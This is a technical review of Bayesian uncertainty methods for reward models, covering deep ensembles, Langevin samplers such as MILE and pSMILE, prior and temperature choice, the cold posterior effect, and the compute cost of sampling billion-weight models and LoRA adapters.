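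Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) defend ensembles differently in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*. They use the data to choose the prior, and prove that a prior concentrated entirely on networks with the best possible fit makes the data most probable. These networks all fit equally well, so the data don't reweight them and the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble of such networks is then an exact Bayesian average. The proof is correct but gives little reason to trust the spread of the ensemble's predictions, because five nearly identical networks would qualify as easily as five very different ones. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest that such a prior is probably too strong. They also cite Abe and colleagues, who found that a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble matches its uncertainty estimates, so the benefit of ensembles may come from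 accuracy rather than diversity.

Part of the disagreement is about what an ensemble is for. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* argues that accurate predictions don't require draws from the true posterior. That is a reasonable defence of ensembles when people use only the average prediction. But a reward model's uncertainty estimate also depends on the spread of predictions, which an ensemble can distort by representing the modes in the wrong proportions. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) compared methods against the same HMC results and found that ensembles with random members, for instance through dropout, came closer to those results than plain ensembles did.

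### Short chains from trained networks

An ensemble covers several modes but takes only one network from each, while a chain explores one region thoroughly. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) combine the two in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (MILE), which trains several networks separately and starts a short chain from each. The sampler moves the weights at constant speed, and the gradient changes only the direction of movement. Exact motion would conserve a quantity called the energy, so any change in it measures the numerical error and helps to set the step size.

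Each chain runs for 60,000 steps. The first 50,000 are for burn-in and tuning, and the last 10,000 yield 100 or 1,000 saved draws. Every step needs two gradients on the full dataset. On a protein dataset, with a network of two 16-unit layers, training the ensemble took 12.4 minutes and sampling took another 19.5. The same design with an adaptive form of HMC took 153 minutes and gave slightly worse predictions.

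The classification tests used networks of 850 to 106,190 weights, and show how much each ingredient adds:

| Network and data | One network | One chain | Ensemble | MILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,452 weights, clothing images | 74.2% | 76.7% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| 61,706 weights, clothing images | 89.0% | 91.9% | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| 106,190 weights, film reviews | 78.6% | 79.0% | 78.6% | 78.8% |

For the smallest network in the table, most of the gain in accuracy came from using separate starting points. For the middle one, a single chain did as well as the whole ensemble. For the film reviews, nothing helped much. The kind of variation that matters therefore depends on the network and the data.

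MILE needs full-dataset gradients, which makes it impractical for large problems. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* Their version, pSMILE, relies on the randomness of the minibatches instead of adding its own noise. The gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and this imbalance biases the draws, so pSMILE rescales each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise. It also rejects any step whose energy error is above roughly the 98th percentile of recent errors, because large networks diverge without this check.

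The table gives accuracy and the average log-probability of the correct label. Log-probabilities closer to 0 are better. Cyclical SGLD alternates between large steps that explore and small steps that sample.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 11.2 million weights | Imagenette photographs, 22 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 90.0%, −0.303 | 76.9%, −0.986 |
| SGHMC | 91.0%, −0.291 | 75.8%, −0.784 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 91.4%, −0.258 | 76.4%, −0.782 |
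| pSMILE | 91.4%, −0.260 | 77.3%, −0.771 |

All three samplers improved the predicted probabilities, and using any of them mattered more than which one was used, particularly on Imagenette. pSMILE was easier to tune. On a 10.8-million-weight language model, it improved on the ensemble at every initial step size across four orders of magnitude, while SGHMC failed badly at some. These scores measure predictions on held-out data, so they don't establish that the spread of the draws matches the posterior. If the chains stay in their starting modes, the ensemble also determines the share of draws from each mode, however well each chain samples locally.

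### What fine-tuning does to the modes

None of these experiments sampled a reward model fine-tuned from a pretrained language model, so we can only infer what they imply for reward models. Fine-tuning probably removes the problem of permuted copies, because every run starts with the hidden units in the same order and small weight changes are unlikely to reorder them. This fits the observation behind *WARM* that the weights of such models can be averaged.

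Rival modes are probably harder to reach when reward models are fine-tuned from one pretrained network. In the theorem of Wild and colleagues, an ensemble's variety comes from its random starts, but these models start from nearly the same point, apart from the final layer. Short chains started from them would explore the same neighbourhood, in line with Gleave and Irving's conjecture about ensembles. With full fine-tuning, modes near other pretrained networks are still part of the posterior, but a chain would have to travel very far to find them. With LoRA, the pretrained weights are fixed, so those modes are not in the adapter's posterior and even a perfect sampler would miss them.

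The neighbourhood may still contain quite different reward models, as the HMC results suggest. If the pretrained network already represents length and correctness separately, fine-tuning may only have to change how much each affects the reward. The posterior would then look more like the linear head's single ridge than like two peaks, and one long chain could cover it. A developer could test this by pretraining the same architecture with two seeds, running several chains from each, and comparing their margins on responses from an optimised policy. If the margins are similar across chains from the same pretrained model but differ between the two models, sampling from only one model would understate the uncertainty.

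## Choosing the prior and the temperature

Training only a LoRA adapter is already a choice of prior, because it keeps the pretrained weights fixed. Every reward model needs a prior because a finite set of comparisons fits infinitely many scoring rules. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model can generalise only if it favours some rules in advance. The prior sets that preference, and the temperature controls how tightly the posterior concentrates around the weights that fit best.

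### How far scores can vary without data

The prior matters most for responses that the comparisons don't cover. In the earlier linear head, 100 comparisons test feature 1 and none test feature 2. If the prior precision is λ and each comparison adds 0.25 of curvature, the variances of the two weights are 1/(25 + λ) and 1/λ. Halving λ from 1 to 0.5 raises the first variance by about 2%, from 0.0385 to 0.0392, and doubles the second, from 1 to 2.

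Accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore gives little guidance on λ. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* found that a very small prior variance hurt performance, but a wide range of larger values worked about equally well. Those results come from test data similar to the training data. On an unfamiliar response, different prior variances within that range could give very different error bars.

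The same λ can also imply different margin sizes for different backbones. Suppose a backbone produces 4,096 features and two responses typically differ by about 1 in each. Under the prior, the margin has a standard deviation of √(4,096/λ), which is 64 when λ = 1. A random draw from this prior would give about 94% of pairs a preference probability below 0.01 or above 0.99. Setting λ to 1,024 reduces the standard deviation to 2, which is far more plausible. Before any training, a developer can decide how large margins could reasonably be and solve for the precision λ.

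In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) ran a similar check on an image classifier. They drew random weights from a standard normal prior and looked at the predictions on the training images. With each draw, the classifier favoured the same few classes for almost every image, which is an unreasonable starting belief.

### Which weights can move, and from where

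Ordinary weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. This suits an adapter, because an adapter of zeros leaves the pretrained model unchanged, but it's a strange assumption for the pretrained weights. Suppose a pretrained weight is 0.5 and the comparisons don't depend on it. Under a standard normal prior, its posterior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a long sampling chain would erase what the model learned in pretraining. The problem isn't apparent in ordinary fine-tuning, which is short and barely moves such a weight.

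Centring the Gaussian on the pretrained weights w₀ avoids this. It adds (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the energy, so with a prior standard deviation of 0.1 the untested weight stays at 0.5 ± 0.1. Where comparisons are missing, the reward model defaults to the pretrained model and inherits its biases, including the preferences for certain words that Christian and colleagues traced to Llama and Gemma.

A Gaussian prior on a LoRA adapter applies to the entries of its two small matrices, and the change to a pretrained weight is a sum of products of those entries. For rank r and prior standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, that change has

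prior variance = r σ_A² σ_B²,

before any scaling factor. With rank 8 and both standard deviations at 0.1, the change has a standard deviation of 0.028. Halving the prior precision of both matrices quadruples the variance of the change, where it would double the variance of an ordinary weight.

Putting a prior on the head alone is the most restrictive option, because it treats the backbone's features as certain.

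### Heavy tails and priors on predictions

Laplace, Student-t and Cauchy priors have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so they allow a few large weights among many small ones. That would suit a reward that depends on only a few features. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments by Fortuin and colleagues in which heavy-tailed priors improved fully connected networks but helped convolutional ones less. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reports 86.6% accuracy on film reviews with a Gaussian prior and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic one.

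Heavy-tailed priors can also make the standard deviation meaningless as an error bar. If a linear head has an independent Cauchy prior on each weight, the weight on an untested feature keeps that prior. A Cauchy distribution has no finite variance, so the sample standard deviation of any margin that depends on that feature does not converge, however many draws the developer takes. The developer would have to report a range instead, such as the middle 90% of draws.

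A prior can also apply directly to the network's predictions. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, add a term that favours confident predictions on the training inputs without specifying which label is correct. A parameter α controls its strength. If all probabilities were otherwise equally likely, a single observed choice between two options would give that option an average probability of

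(1 + α) / (1 + 2α).

This is 0.67 for the ordinary likelihood (α = 1) and 0.92 for α = 0.1. The term covers only the training inputs, so it doesn't require confident predictions on unfamiliar ones.

### The cold posterior effect

A temperature T changes the posterior from exp(−U(w)) to exp(−U(w)/T), where U is the energy. SGLD implements this by multiplying the injected noise by √T. Setting T to 0.1 has the same effect as counting every comparison ten times and dividing the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. As T approaches 0, the draws concentrate on the weights with the lowest energy, which are the target of ordinary training with weight decay.

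If the prior and likelihood are right and the sampler is accurate, T = 1 should give the best predictions on average. But when Wenzel and colleagues sampled a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on film reviews, both predicted worse at T = 1 than a single network trained in the ordinary way. On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 0.1 gave much better accuracy and probabilities, and even T = 0.0001 beat both T = 1 and the single network. The film-review model did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this improvement below T = 1 the cold posterior effect. Several earlier papers had used cold posteriors without emphasising it, one of them because of a coding mistake.

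Some researchers apply the temperature only to the likelihood, not to the prior. With a Gaussian prior, the two versions are identical after rescaling the prior variance, and Kapoor and colleagues found that both improved predictions equally. But if the prior variance stays fixed, the two versions handle missing data very differently, as the two-feature head shows.

| Setting | Variance along the tested feature | Variance along the untested feature |
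|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, T = 1 | 0.0385 | 1.0 |
| λ = 0.5, T = 1 | 0.0392 | 2.0 |
| λ = 1, T = 0.1 on the whole posterior | 0.0038 | 0.1 |
| λ = 1, T = 0.1 on the likelihood only | 0.0040 | 1.0 |

Cooling the whole posterior removes 90% of the variance along a feature that no comparison tested. Cooling only the likelihood leaves that variance unchanged.

### Why sharper posteriors predicted better

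To check whether an inaccurate sampler caused the cold posterior effect, Wenzel and colleagues tested theirs on small networks with synthetic data drawn from the prior, where T = 1 is correct by construction. Their sampler agreed closely with HMC, and both did best at T = 1. On CIFAR-10, cold temperatures performed best at every batch size from 32 to 256, so minibatch noise alone can't explain the effect. Noci and colleagues add that other researchers found the effect in Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula, so it can occur without poor sampling.

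The film-review result is harder to interpret. When *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* repeated that task with HMC, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood. But the paper used a prior variance of 1/40, whereas Wenzel and colleagues had used 1, so either the sampler or the prior could explain the different result.

For the images, the main cause was data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped or cropped copies. Turning it off in Wenzel and colleagues' code removed the effect. Kapoor and colleagues explain that if each image has K possible versions and the sampler picks one at random at each step, each version contributes on average only 1/K of its log-likelihood. That amounts to a temperature of K on the enlarged dataset, and lowering the temperature reverses this. In their experiments, the best temperature fell as the augmentation became more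 varied. It was about 1 for simple flips, between 0.01 and 0.1 for random crops, and 0.0001 or less for a very diverse scheme called AugMix.

Cooling to a temperature of 1/K is the exact correction only if the network's predictions on the K versions are independent. If the versions are identical, the extra ones add no information, and cooling would count the same label K times.

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, attributes the cold posterior effect to the way people build datasets. Suppose S annotators label each image and the dataset keeps only the images on which they all agree. If the model gives one annotator's label probability p, the probability that all S annotators choose that label is p^S. Counting the agreed label only once underweights the log-likelihood by a factor of S, which a temperature of about 1/S corrects.

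Aitchison tested the theory in three ways. On CIFAR-10 images with about 50 human labels each, cooling helped a lot when the network was trained on one label per image and very little when it was trained on all 50. On galaxy photographs, cooling changed the test error by a factor of about 3 when the dataset contained only the images that labelers agreed on most, compared with about 20% for a random selection. When Aitchison added random errors to CIFAR-10 labels, the benefit of cooling shrank and then reversed.

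Noci and colleagues found less support for this theory. CIFAR-10 is carefully curated, yet they saw no cold posterior effect on it without data augmentation. When they simulated the filtering with a trained network as the annotator, the effect appeared only if they filtered the test set too. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) also treats curation as only part of the explanation.

Noci and colleagues make a stronger case against the prior. A bad prior should do the most damage on small datasets, because the likelihood has fewer examples to outweigh it. They trained without augmentation on random subsets of a dataset of house-number photographs. They found no cold posterior effect on the full dataset, but it appeared on subsets and grew as they shrank from 32,768 images to 4,096. Curation can't explain this, because a random subset is just as curated as the whole. Wenzel and colleagues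 also found that larger networks needed lower temperatures, and that changing the prior variance didn't remove the effect on CIFAR-10, though they used augmentation there.

Noci and colleagues conclude that augmentation, curation and a bad prior can each produce the effect on their own. Kapoor and colleagues think that in all three cases the model assumes more randomness in the labels than there is. Their results with a prior on predictions support this. With the ordinary likelihood and augmentation on CIFAR-10, the best temperature was 0.001, but with their prior the accuracy was roughly the same at every temperature. Their explanation works well for datasets with nearly certain labels, but it is less convincing for the small subsets, where the posterior may instead be too wide in directions the data don't constrain.

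### Prior family, inference method and temperature compared

Most of this evidence comes from samplers that need a lot of compute. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) tested whether the same findings hold for methods that need less. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. They used Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors, and tempered the whole posterior at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. They ran each setting with three random seeds and no data augmentation.

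They compared seven methods. Bayes by Backprop and the newer IVON both fitted variational Gaussians with a separate variance for each weight. The third method was a linearised Laplace approximation with diagonal curvature, which they ran only with the priors their software supported. The other four trained groups of networks that repel one another, using either Stein variational gradient descent, in which the networks share gradients, or D'Angelo and Fortuin's repulsive ensembles. Each of these had two versions, one with repulsion between weights and one with repulsion between outputs.

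The choice of prior family made almost no difference. For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the different priors largely overlapped at all temperatures, as did the curves for the other measures, which assessed the quality of the predicted probabilities. Results differed somewhat between priors in a few cases, such as repulsive ensembles on Fashion-MNIST, but much less than they differed between methods.

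| Method | Benefit from cooling | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Variational Gaussians | Pronounced | Weakest, even at their best temperatures |
| Linearised Laplace | Pronounced on some measures, mixed overall | Good log-likelihood, poor calibration |
| Repulsion between weights | Little | Often matched or beat ordinary training |
| Repulsion between outputs | Slight | Often matched or beat ordinary training |

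Augmentation can't explain the strong effect for variational Gaussians, because none was used. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the approximation is the cause, citing a proof that such Gaussians can overstate the variance of predictions while understating the variance of the weights. Cooling partly corrects the excess variance in predictions. The repulsive ensembles may be steady for a simpler reason. Lowering T strengthens the pull towards good weights but leaves the repulsion unchanged, so at T = 10⁻⁷ a repulsive ensemble is nearly an ordinary one. If its scores hardly change as T falls, the repulsion was probably adding little to them.

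Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the inference method first, then tuning the temperature, then comparing prior families. They tested no Langevin sampler and no language model. The lack of a Langevin sampler matters because the earlier experiments in which heavy-tailed priors helped used stochastic-gradient samplers, while variational Gaussians in that earlier work were insensitive to the prior. Cheng and colleagues also fixed the scale of each prior, so their results don't suggest that scale is unimportant. All their measurements used ordinary test images, where the prior has the least influence.

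### What carries over to preference data

None of these experiments used human preferences, so any lesson for reward models is an inference. The clearest difference is that preference labels are noisy, whereas cooling helped most where labels were almost certain. Eisenstein and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter reward models, for example, predicted only about 71% of choices between Reddit summaries. An average probability of 0.67 after one label is far too low for a clear photograph of a cat, but it seems reasonable for a choice between two summaries. Aitchison's experiment with added label errors also suggests that cooling helps less when labels are noisy, so T = 1 is a sensible starting point for unfiltered comparisons.

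A temperature above 1 may even be better. Noci and colleagues describe work in which a model assumed the same amount of noise everywhere when it varied, and a warm posterior reduced the resulting overfitting. Gleave and Irving found that the noise in human comparisons is also very uneven.

Filtering for agreement inflates the margin that the reward model learns. Suppose each annotator prefers response A with probability 0.73, which corresponds to a margin of 1, and the developer keeps only pairs on which three annotators agree. About 41% of such pairs survive, and A wins 95% of those, so the reward model learns a margin of 3. Aitchison's theory suggests T = 1/3 for these data. But if the developer ignores the discarded pairs, cooling only narrows the posterior around the inflated margin. Keeping every annotator's label on every pair avoids this inflation.

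Aitchison's formula doesn't apply when preference data are filtered by something other than agreement between annotators. For example, Wang and colleagues describe a dataset of 26 million preference pairs, selected from 40 million to reduce biases towards length and formatting.

Developers can also cool a posterior by accident. If they present a pair in both orders, a reward model gets exactly the same loss twice, so counting both as separate comparisons is equivalent to tempering the likelihood with T = 0.5. Splitting a ranking into pairs has a similar but milder effect. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, but if A beats B and B beats C, A's win over C is already implied.

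The prior will probably still matter as data accumulate. An adapter with 6 million weights and 50,000 comparisons has 120 weights per comparison, so the data will barely constrain many directions in weight space.

### An order for the choices

The developer first decides which weights can vary, because changing the temperature cannot make a fixed weight vary, and then chooses the centre and scale of the prior. For pretrained weights, the prior should be centred on their trained values. The developer can set the scale by drawing weights from the prior and checking whether the resulting margins on unfamiliar pairs look plausible. Setting the scale comes earlier here than in the advice of Cheng and colleagues because the scale controls the uncertainty where data are missing.

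The next step is to choose the inference method and run it at T = 1, counting each independent judgement once. The developer should check the sampler before changing the temperature, for example by halving the step size. If the predictions are still poor, tempering only the likelihood is safer than cooling the whole posterior. The developer can use a Gaussian prior by default and leave the choice of prior family until last.

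Tuning the temperature on held-out comparisons can improve predictions, but the posterior then no longer follows from the stated prior and data alone. Its width is fitted to those comparisons, so they can't also serve as an independent test. They are also poor evidence about the width, because averaged preference probabilities barely reflect it, as the Laplace example showed. A temperature chosen this way may mostly reflect errors in the likelihood or the sampler. Aitchison warns that heavy tempering may be needed because of a problem with the inference or the prior, which should be fixed directly.

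Cooling can also make a reward model's uncertainty less useful as a warning. In the earlier example of a hidden unit with an untested weight, cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.1 lowers the unit's average output on the unfamiliar response from 1.76 to 1.07, and the standard deviation from 2.08 to 0.83. The average score becomes more accurate, which fits the finding of *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that colder posteriors performed better on noisy images. But the penalised score, the average minus one standard deviation, rises from −0.32 to 0.24, even though no new comparison supports the increase.

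## What sampling costs on models with billions of weights

The sampling experiments described so far used networks of at most about 100 million weights. The largest documented case appears to be *Patterning in Practice*, in which Wang and colleagues ran SGLD on all nine billion weights of a reward model. The model started from Gemma 2 9B and was trained for one pass through Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public set of comparisons. Sampling it and measuring the results took about 2,000 hours of computation on Nvidia B200 GPUs.

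### Where the 2,000 hours went

Wang and colleagues ran four chains with minibatches of 16 comparisons and saved a draw every 30 steps. If the 100 draws they list are per chain, the run made 12,000 updates and computed gradients on 192,000 comparisons, or about 2.6 passes through the dataset's 74,508 comparisons. These updates would then have required less than three times as many gradients as the original training.

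Wang and colleagues probably used most of their computation to evaluate the loss on every training comparison under every draw. With 400 draws and 74,508 comparisons, that is about 30 million evaluations. A gradient takes roughly as much compute as three evaluations, so by this estimate sampling accounts for about 2% of the total, or 40 GPU-hours. Its true share may be higher, because small minibatches use a GPU inefficiently.

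Sampling also requires a lot of storage. One draw of nine billion weights takes 18 GB in a 16-bit format, so 400 draws take about 7 terabytes. A developer who needs only the losses can compute them while the chain runs and discard the weights, since 30 million losses fit in about 120 MB. But error bars on future responses require keeping the weights.

### A localised and very warm posterior

The draws did not come from the ordinary weight posterior. Their target was

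p(w) ∝ exp(−300 L(w) − (50,000/2) ‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the average loss and w* is the trained reward model. This is a localised posterior, because the quadratic penalty holds the chain near w*. By itself, the penalty gives each weight a standard deviation of 1/√50,000, or about 0.0045. Wang and colleagues localise because the full posterior may spread over many separate regions, and they wanted to study the solution that training had found.

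The penalty has the same form as a Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained weights, but it is centred on weights already trained on the same comparisons, so the data are counted twice. Its strength is also a sampler setting, chosen to keep the chain near that centre. Where the comparisons provide no information, this setting determines the size of the error bars, and a penalty four times weaker would roughly double them.

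The factor of 300 replaces the usual factor, the number of comparisons (74,508), so the data count as only 300 comparisons. This corresponds to a temperature of about 250. Noisy human judgements might justify a temperature somewhat above 1, but not one close to 250.

With these settings, the draws vary almost as much in directions the data constrain as in directions they don't. In a direction in weight space where the average loss has a curvature of 10, the standard deviation is 1/√(300 × 10 + 50,000), or 0.0043. It is 0.0045 in a direction that no comparison tests. If the data had their full weight, the standard deviation in the first direction would be 0.0011, about a quarter of that in the second. At a weight of 300, the penalty outweighs the data in every direction with a curvature below 167.

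The chains do move quickly under such a strong penalty. Wang and colleagues used RMSProp preconditioning, which divided each weight's step by its gradient size plus a constant of 0.1. A typical gradient entry would reach 0.1 only if the whole gradient had a length of about 9,500, far more than is usual in fine-tuning. Most weights therefore probably had nearly the same step size, 10⁻⁶, and each step closed 2.5% of the gap to w*. Draws 30 steps apart would then have a correlation of 0.47, making the 400 draws worth about 145 independent ones.

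### What the draws measured

Wang and colleagues used the draws to find out how each training comparison affects the reward model's biases. Their test was RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. On its Easy comparisons the correct answer is also the longer or more heavily formatted one, and on its Hard comparisons the incorrect answer is. For a benchmark loss φ and a training comparison with loss ℓ, they computed

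χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

across the draws. They call this quantity a susceptibility. If the draws that fit a comparison unusually well also do badly on the Hard answers, giving that comparison more weight should make the bias worse. They then solved for the set of weights on all 74,508 comparisons that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

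Accuracy on the Hard comparisons rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five training seeds. Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy barely changed. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, which was used to choose the settings but not to compute the weights. Without any new sampling, the same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 points on one with 27 billion. On a Llama model, the gain was only 2.8 points. A single sampling run can therefore be reused for several related models, though perhaps not for models from other families.

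This is good evidence that the draws contain real information about the data, but little evidence that their spread is the right size. Doubling every covariance would halve the computed adjustments to the weights, but Wang and colleagues tuned the overall strength of those adjustments separately, so an error in scale would cancel out. The same error would remain in an error bar. They published no error bars on rewards and did not test whether the draws disagreed more where the reward model was wrong.

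They caution that their sampler has the problems described earlier, bias from constant step sizes and gaps in convergence theory, and that nobody has characterised the error of their estimator on a finite dataset. They describe the relationship between their samples and the intended posterior as "not under good theoretical control".

### What ordinary error bars would take

A developer who wanted error bars at a temperature of 1 would need far fewer draws, but each would take much longer to produce. Ten independent draws estimate a standard deviation to within about 24%, and 50 to within about 10%. By the scaling derived earlier for a single weight, each independent draw needs about ten passes through the data to keep the excess variance from minibatch noise to 10%. Ten draws would therefore take 100 passes, or 7.5 million gradients, which is roughly 1,500 GPU-hours at the speed implied by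 the Gemma run.

Ten ordinary fine-tuning runs of one pass each would take about 150 GPU-hours by the same estimate. An SGLD draw at this accuracy therefore takes about ten times the compute of an ensemble member. If a variance of twice the true value were acceptable, each draw would take about one pass, the same as an ensemble member.

Wang and colleagues avoided this computation by sampling at a high temperature, which gives the data less weight. When the data count as 300 comparisons, the same scaling gives about 3,000 gradients per independent draw, compared with 745,000 at full weight. But the high temperature also spreads the draws too widely for them to serve as error bars.

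### A benchmark where the answer is known

A sampler that stays near one trained network should at least describe that neighbourhood correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland built their benchmark of deep linear networks to check this. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

where λ is the local learning coefficient. For an ordinary quadratic bowl in d weights, λ is d/2. It is smaller where some directions are flat. In the earlier network with output uv, only one direction at u = v = 1 changes the loss, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

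The draws provide an estimate of λ:

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss over the draws − loss at the starting point),

where β is one over the temperature. The benchmark compares this estimate with the exact value.

Hitchcock and Hoogland generated random networks in four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million weights, with up to 40 layers. They started each chain at a perfect solution, ran it for 50,000 steps on a dataset of a million points, and discarded the first 45,000 steps. They compared plain SGLD, two versions of SGLD with adaptive step sizes based on the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, SGHMC, and SGNHT, a relative of SGHMC that adjusts its own friction.

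Each of the five samplers estimated λ correctly on average at some step size. The Adam version worked over the same wide range of step sizes reported earlier for the RMSProp version. Both varied less between runs and ranked networks by λ more reliably than the other three. But when the step is too large, the Adam version's estimates worsen gradually, with no clear warning.

The ranking is less settled than these results suggest, because the large networks all started from the flattest kind of solution. At other solutions, the exact λ takes too long to compute for networks that large. On small networks of up to about 10,000 weights, Hitchcock and Hoogland could also test more typical solutions. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall on the small networks, and both adaptive samplers consistently overestimated λ. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated λ at the flattest ones.

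The benchmark is a useful minimum standard, since a sampler that gets the local volume wrong can hardly be trusted to produce error bars. But a sampler can pass and still produce bad error bars, because λ depends on the average loss of the draws. Two sets of draws can have the same average loss even though the draws in one set disagree much more about a new response than the draws in the other.

The benchmark's conditions also differed greatly from those of the Gemma run. Its data counted as about 72,000 points instead of 300, its penalty was 1 instead of 50,000, and its chains were about 17 times as long. If preconditioning had little effect on most of Gemma's weights, as the arithmetic above suggests, the benchmark's good results for RMSProp may not apply to Gemma.

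### Langevin noise in fine-tuning

The closest test of calibration uses question-answering language models. In *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026), Sahin, Kaya and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on two Qwen models with four billion weights each. One answered science questions from OpenBookQA, and the other answered yes-or-no questions about medical images.

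The method protects each update from extreme gradients. It computes the gradients on four training examples and finds the geometric median of three, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. It then moves from that point towards the fourth gradient, by a limited distance at most. The AdamW optimiser applies the result, and the method adds Gaussian noise to the weights. Ten separate runs of 5,000 steps produce ten adapters, and the method averages their predicted probabilities.

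The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error, both in percentage points and averaged over four repetitions. It includes two variational methods. One fits a Gaussian to an adapter matrix. The other, from *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), limits the randomness to a space with only as many dimensions as the adapter's rank.

| Method | Accuracy, science | Calibration error, science | Calibration error, medical images |
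|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 91.4 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Standard, outputs rescaled by one constant | 91.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.3 | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 91.6 | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| Laplace | 91.9 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Variational Gaussian | 90.8 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Variational, small subspace | 90.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Plain Langevin | 86.7 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Robust Langevin | 92.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 |

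The robust method had the highest accuracy on both tasks and clearly better calibration than dropout or the ensemble. The variational Gaussian was even better calibrated, especially on the medical images. Rescaling a single model's outputs by one constant calibrated it about as well as the robust method did on science questions and better on medical ones. Laplace made calibration worse on OpenBookQA, though it had helped a great deal there in the 2023 experiments with Llama 2, so these rankings may depend heavily on the model and settings.

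The robust method's success is also weak evidence about Langevin sampling, because the method injected almost no noise. On the science questions, Sahin and colleagues multiplied the standard Langevin noise by 0.000003. At their peak learning rate of 0.0001, the noise moves each weight by about 0.00000004 per step, while AdamW can move it by about 0.0001. On the medical images, the noise was 100 times larger but still only about 1/24 of an AdamW step. The ten adapters are therefore close to an ordinary ensemble and take about as much compute to train. Their advantage over the ensemble in the table probably comes from the protected gradients.

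The measurements of gradient noise may matter more for running SGLD. At 50 points along a training run, Sahin and colleagues compared small-minibatch gradients with the full-dataset gradient. The typical error grew with distance from the final weights, so a chain that moves away from those weights will have noisier gradients and more excess variance than a calculation at the trained weights suggests. They also argue that the errors are heavy-tailed, possibly with infinite variance, but the evidence for this is weaker because, in their main example, the heavy-tailed distribution they fitted ended up at the edge of the range they allowed.

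Their convergence proofs cover such noise, but for a version of the method whose step-size rule differs from AdamW's. The proofs also measure error with the Fisher information, which can be small even when the sampler gives separate modes the wrong proportions.

No one appears to have published a test of SGLD's calibration on a large reward model. The Gemma run was large enough but measured something else. The Qwen experiments measured calibration, but on questions with fixed answers and with almost no Langevin noise.

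### Sampling only the last layer

Sampling fewer weights saves compute. Bayesian REX, a 2020 method for learning rewards from preferences, samples only the last layer's weights and keeps the rest of the network fixed, so the fixed layers process each training response only once. For 74,508 comparisons and 4,096 features, the differences between the paired responses' feature vectors take about 0.6 GB in a 16-bit format. Computing a gradient on the full dataset takes about 1.2 billion arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of what a nine-billion-weight model uses to process one token.

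Most of SGLD's problems disappear at this size, because the developer has enough compute for the full-dataset gradients and the accept-or-reject step that HMC uses. A thousand draws take up 8 MB, and scoring a response under all of them requires one run of the backbone and about four million multiplications.

The Laplace approximation is a strong alternative to sampling the head. According to Hahami and colleagues, a Gaussian last layer requires one forward pass plus a matrix-vector product that grows with the square of the number of features, or about 17 million multiplications in this case. Both methods add very little computation to the backbone's. The Gaussian is nearly exact when there are many comparisons, so sampling the head is worthwhile mainly when comparisons are few or the prior has heavy tails. Neither method captures uncertainty about the features.

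### Sampling an adapter

An adapter lets the features vary as well. An adapter with six million weights takes 12 MB per draw, so 400 draws need about 5 GB instead of 7 TB. Computing each gradient takes only about a third less work, because it skips the gradients for the frozen weights but still has to pass through the whole backbone. Scoring is no faster, because each draw changes the activations in many layers, so the backbone has to run again for every draw.

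*Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) samples adapter weights with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which adds an accept-or-reject step to the Langevin update, and compares it with plain SGLD under two priors. One is a broad Gaussian around zero, with chains that start from independent random draws, and the other is a localised prior centred on the trained adapter, where the chain also starts. Sampling a reward model under both priors would show how much its error bars depend on staying near one solution. But the accept-or-reject step ordinarily needs the loss on the full dataset, which for an adapter means running the backbone on every comparison at every step.

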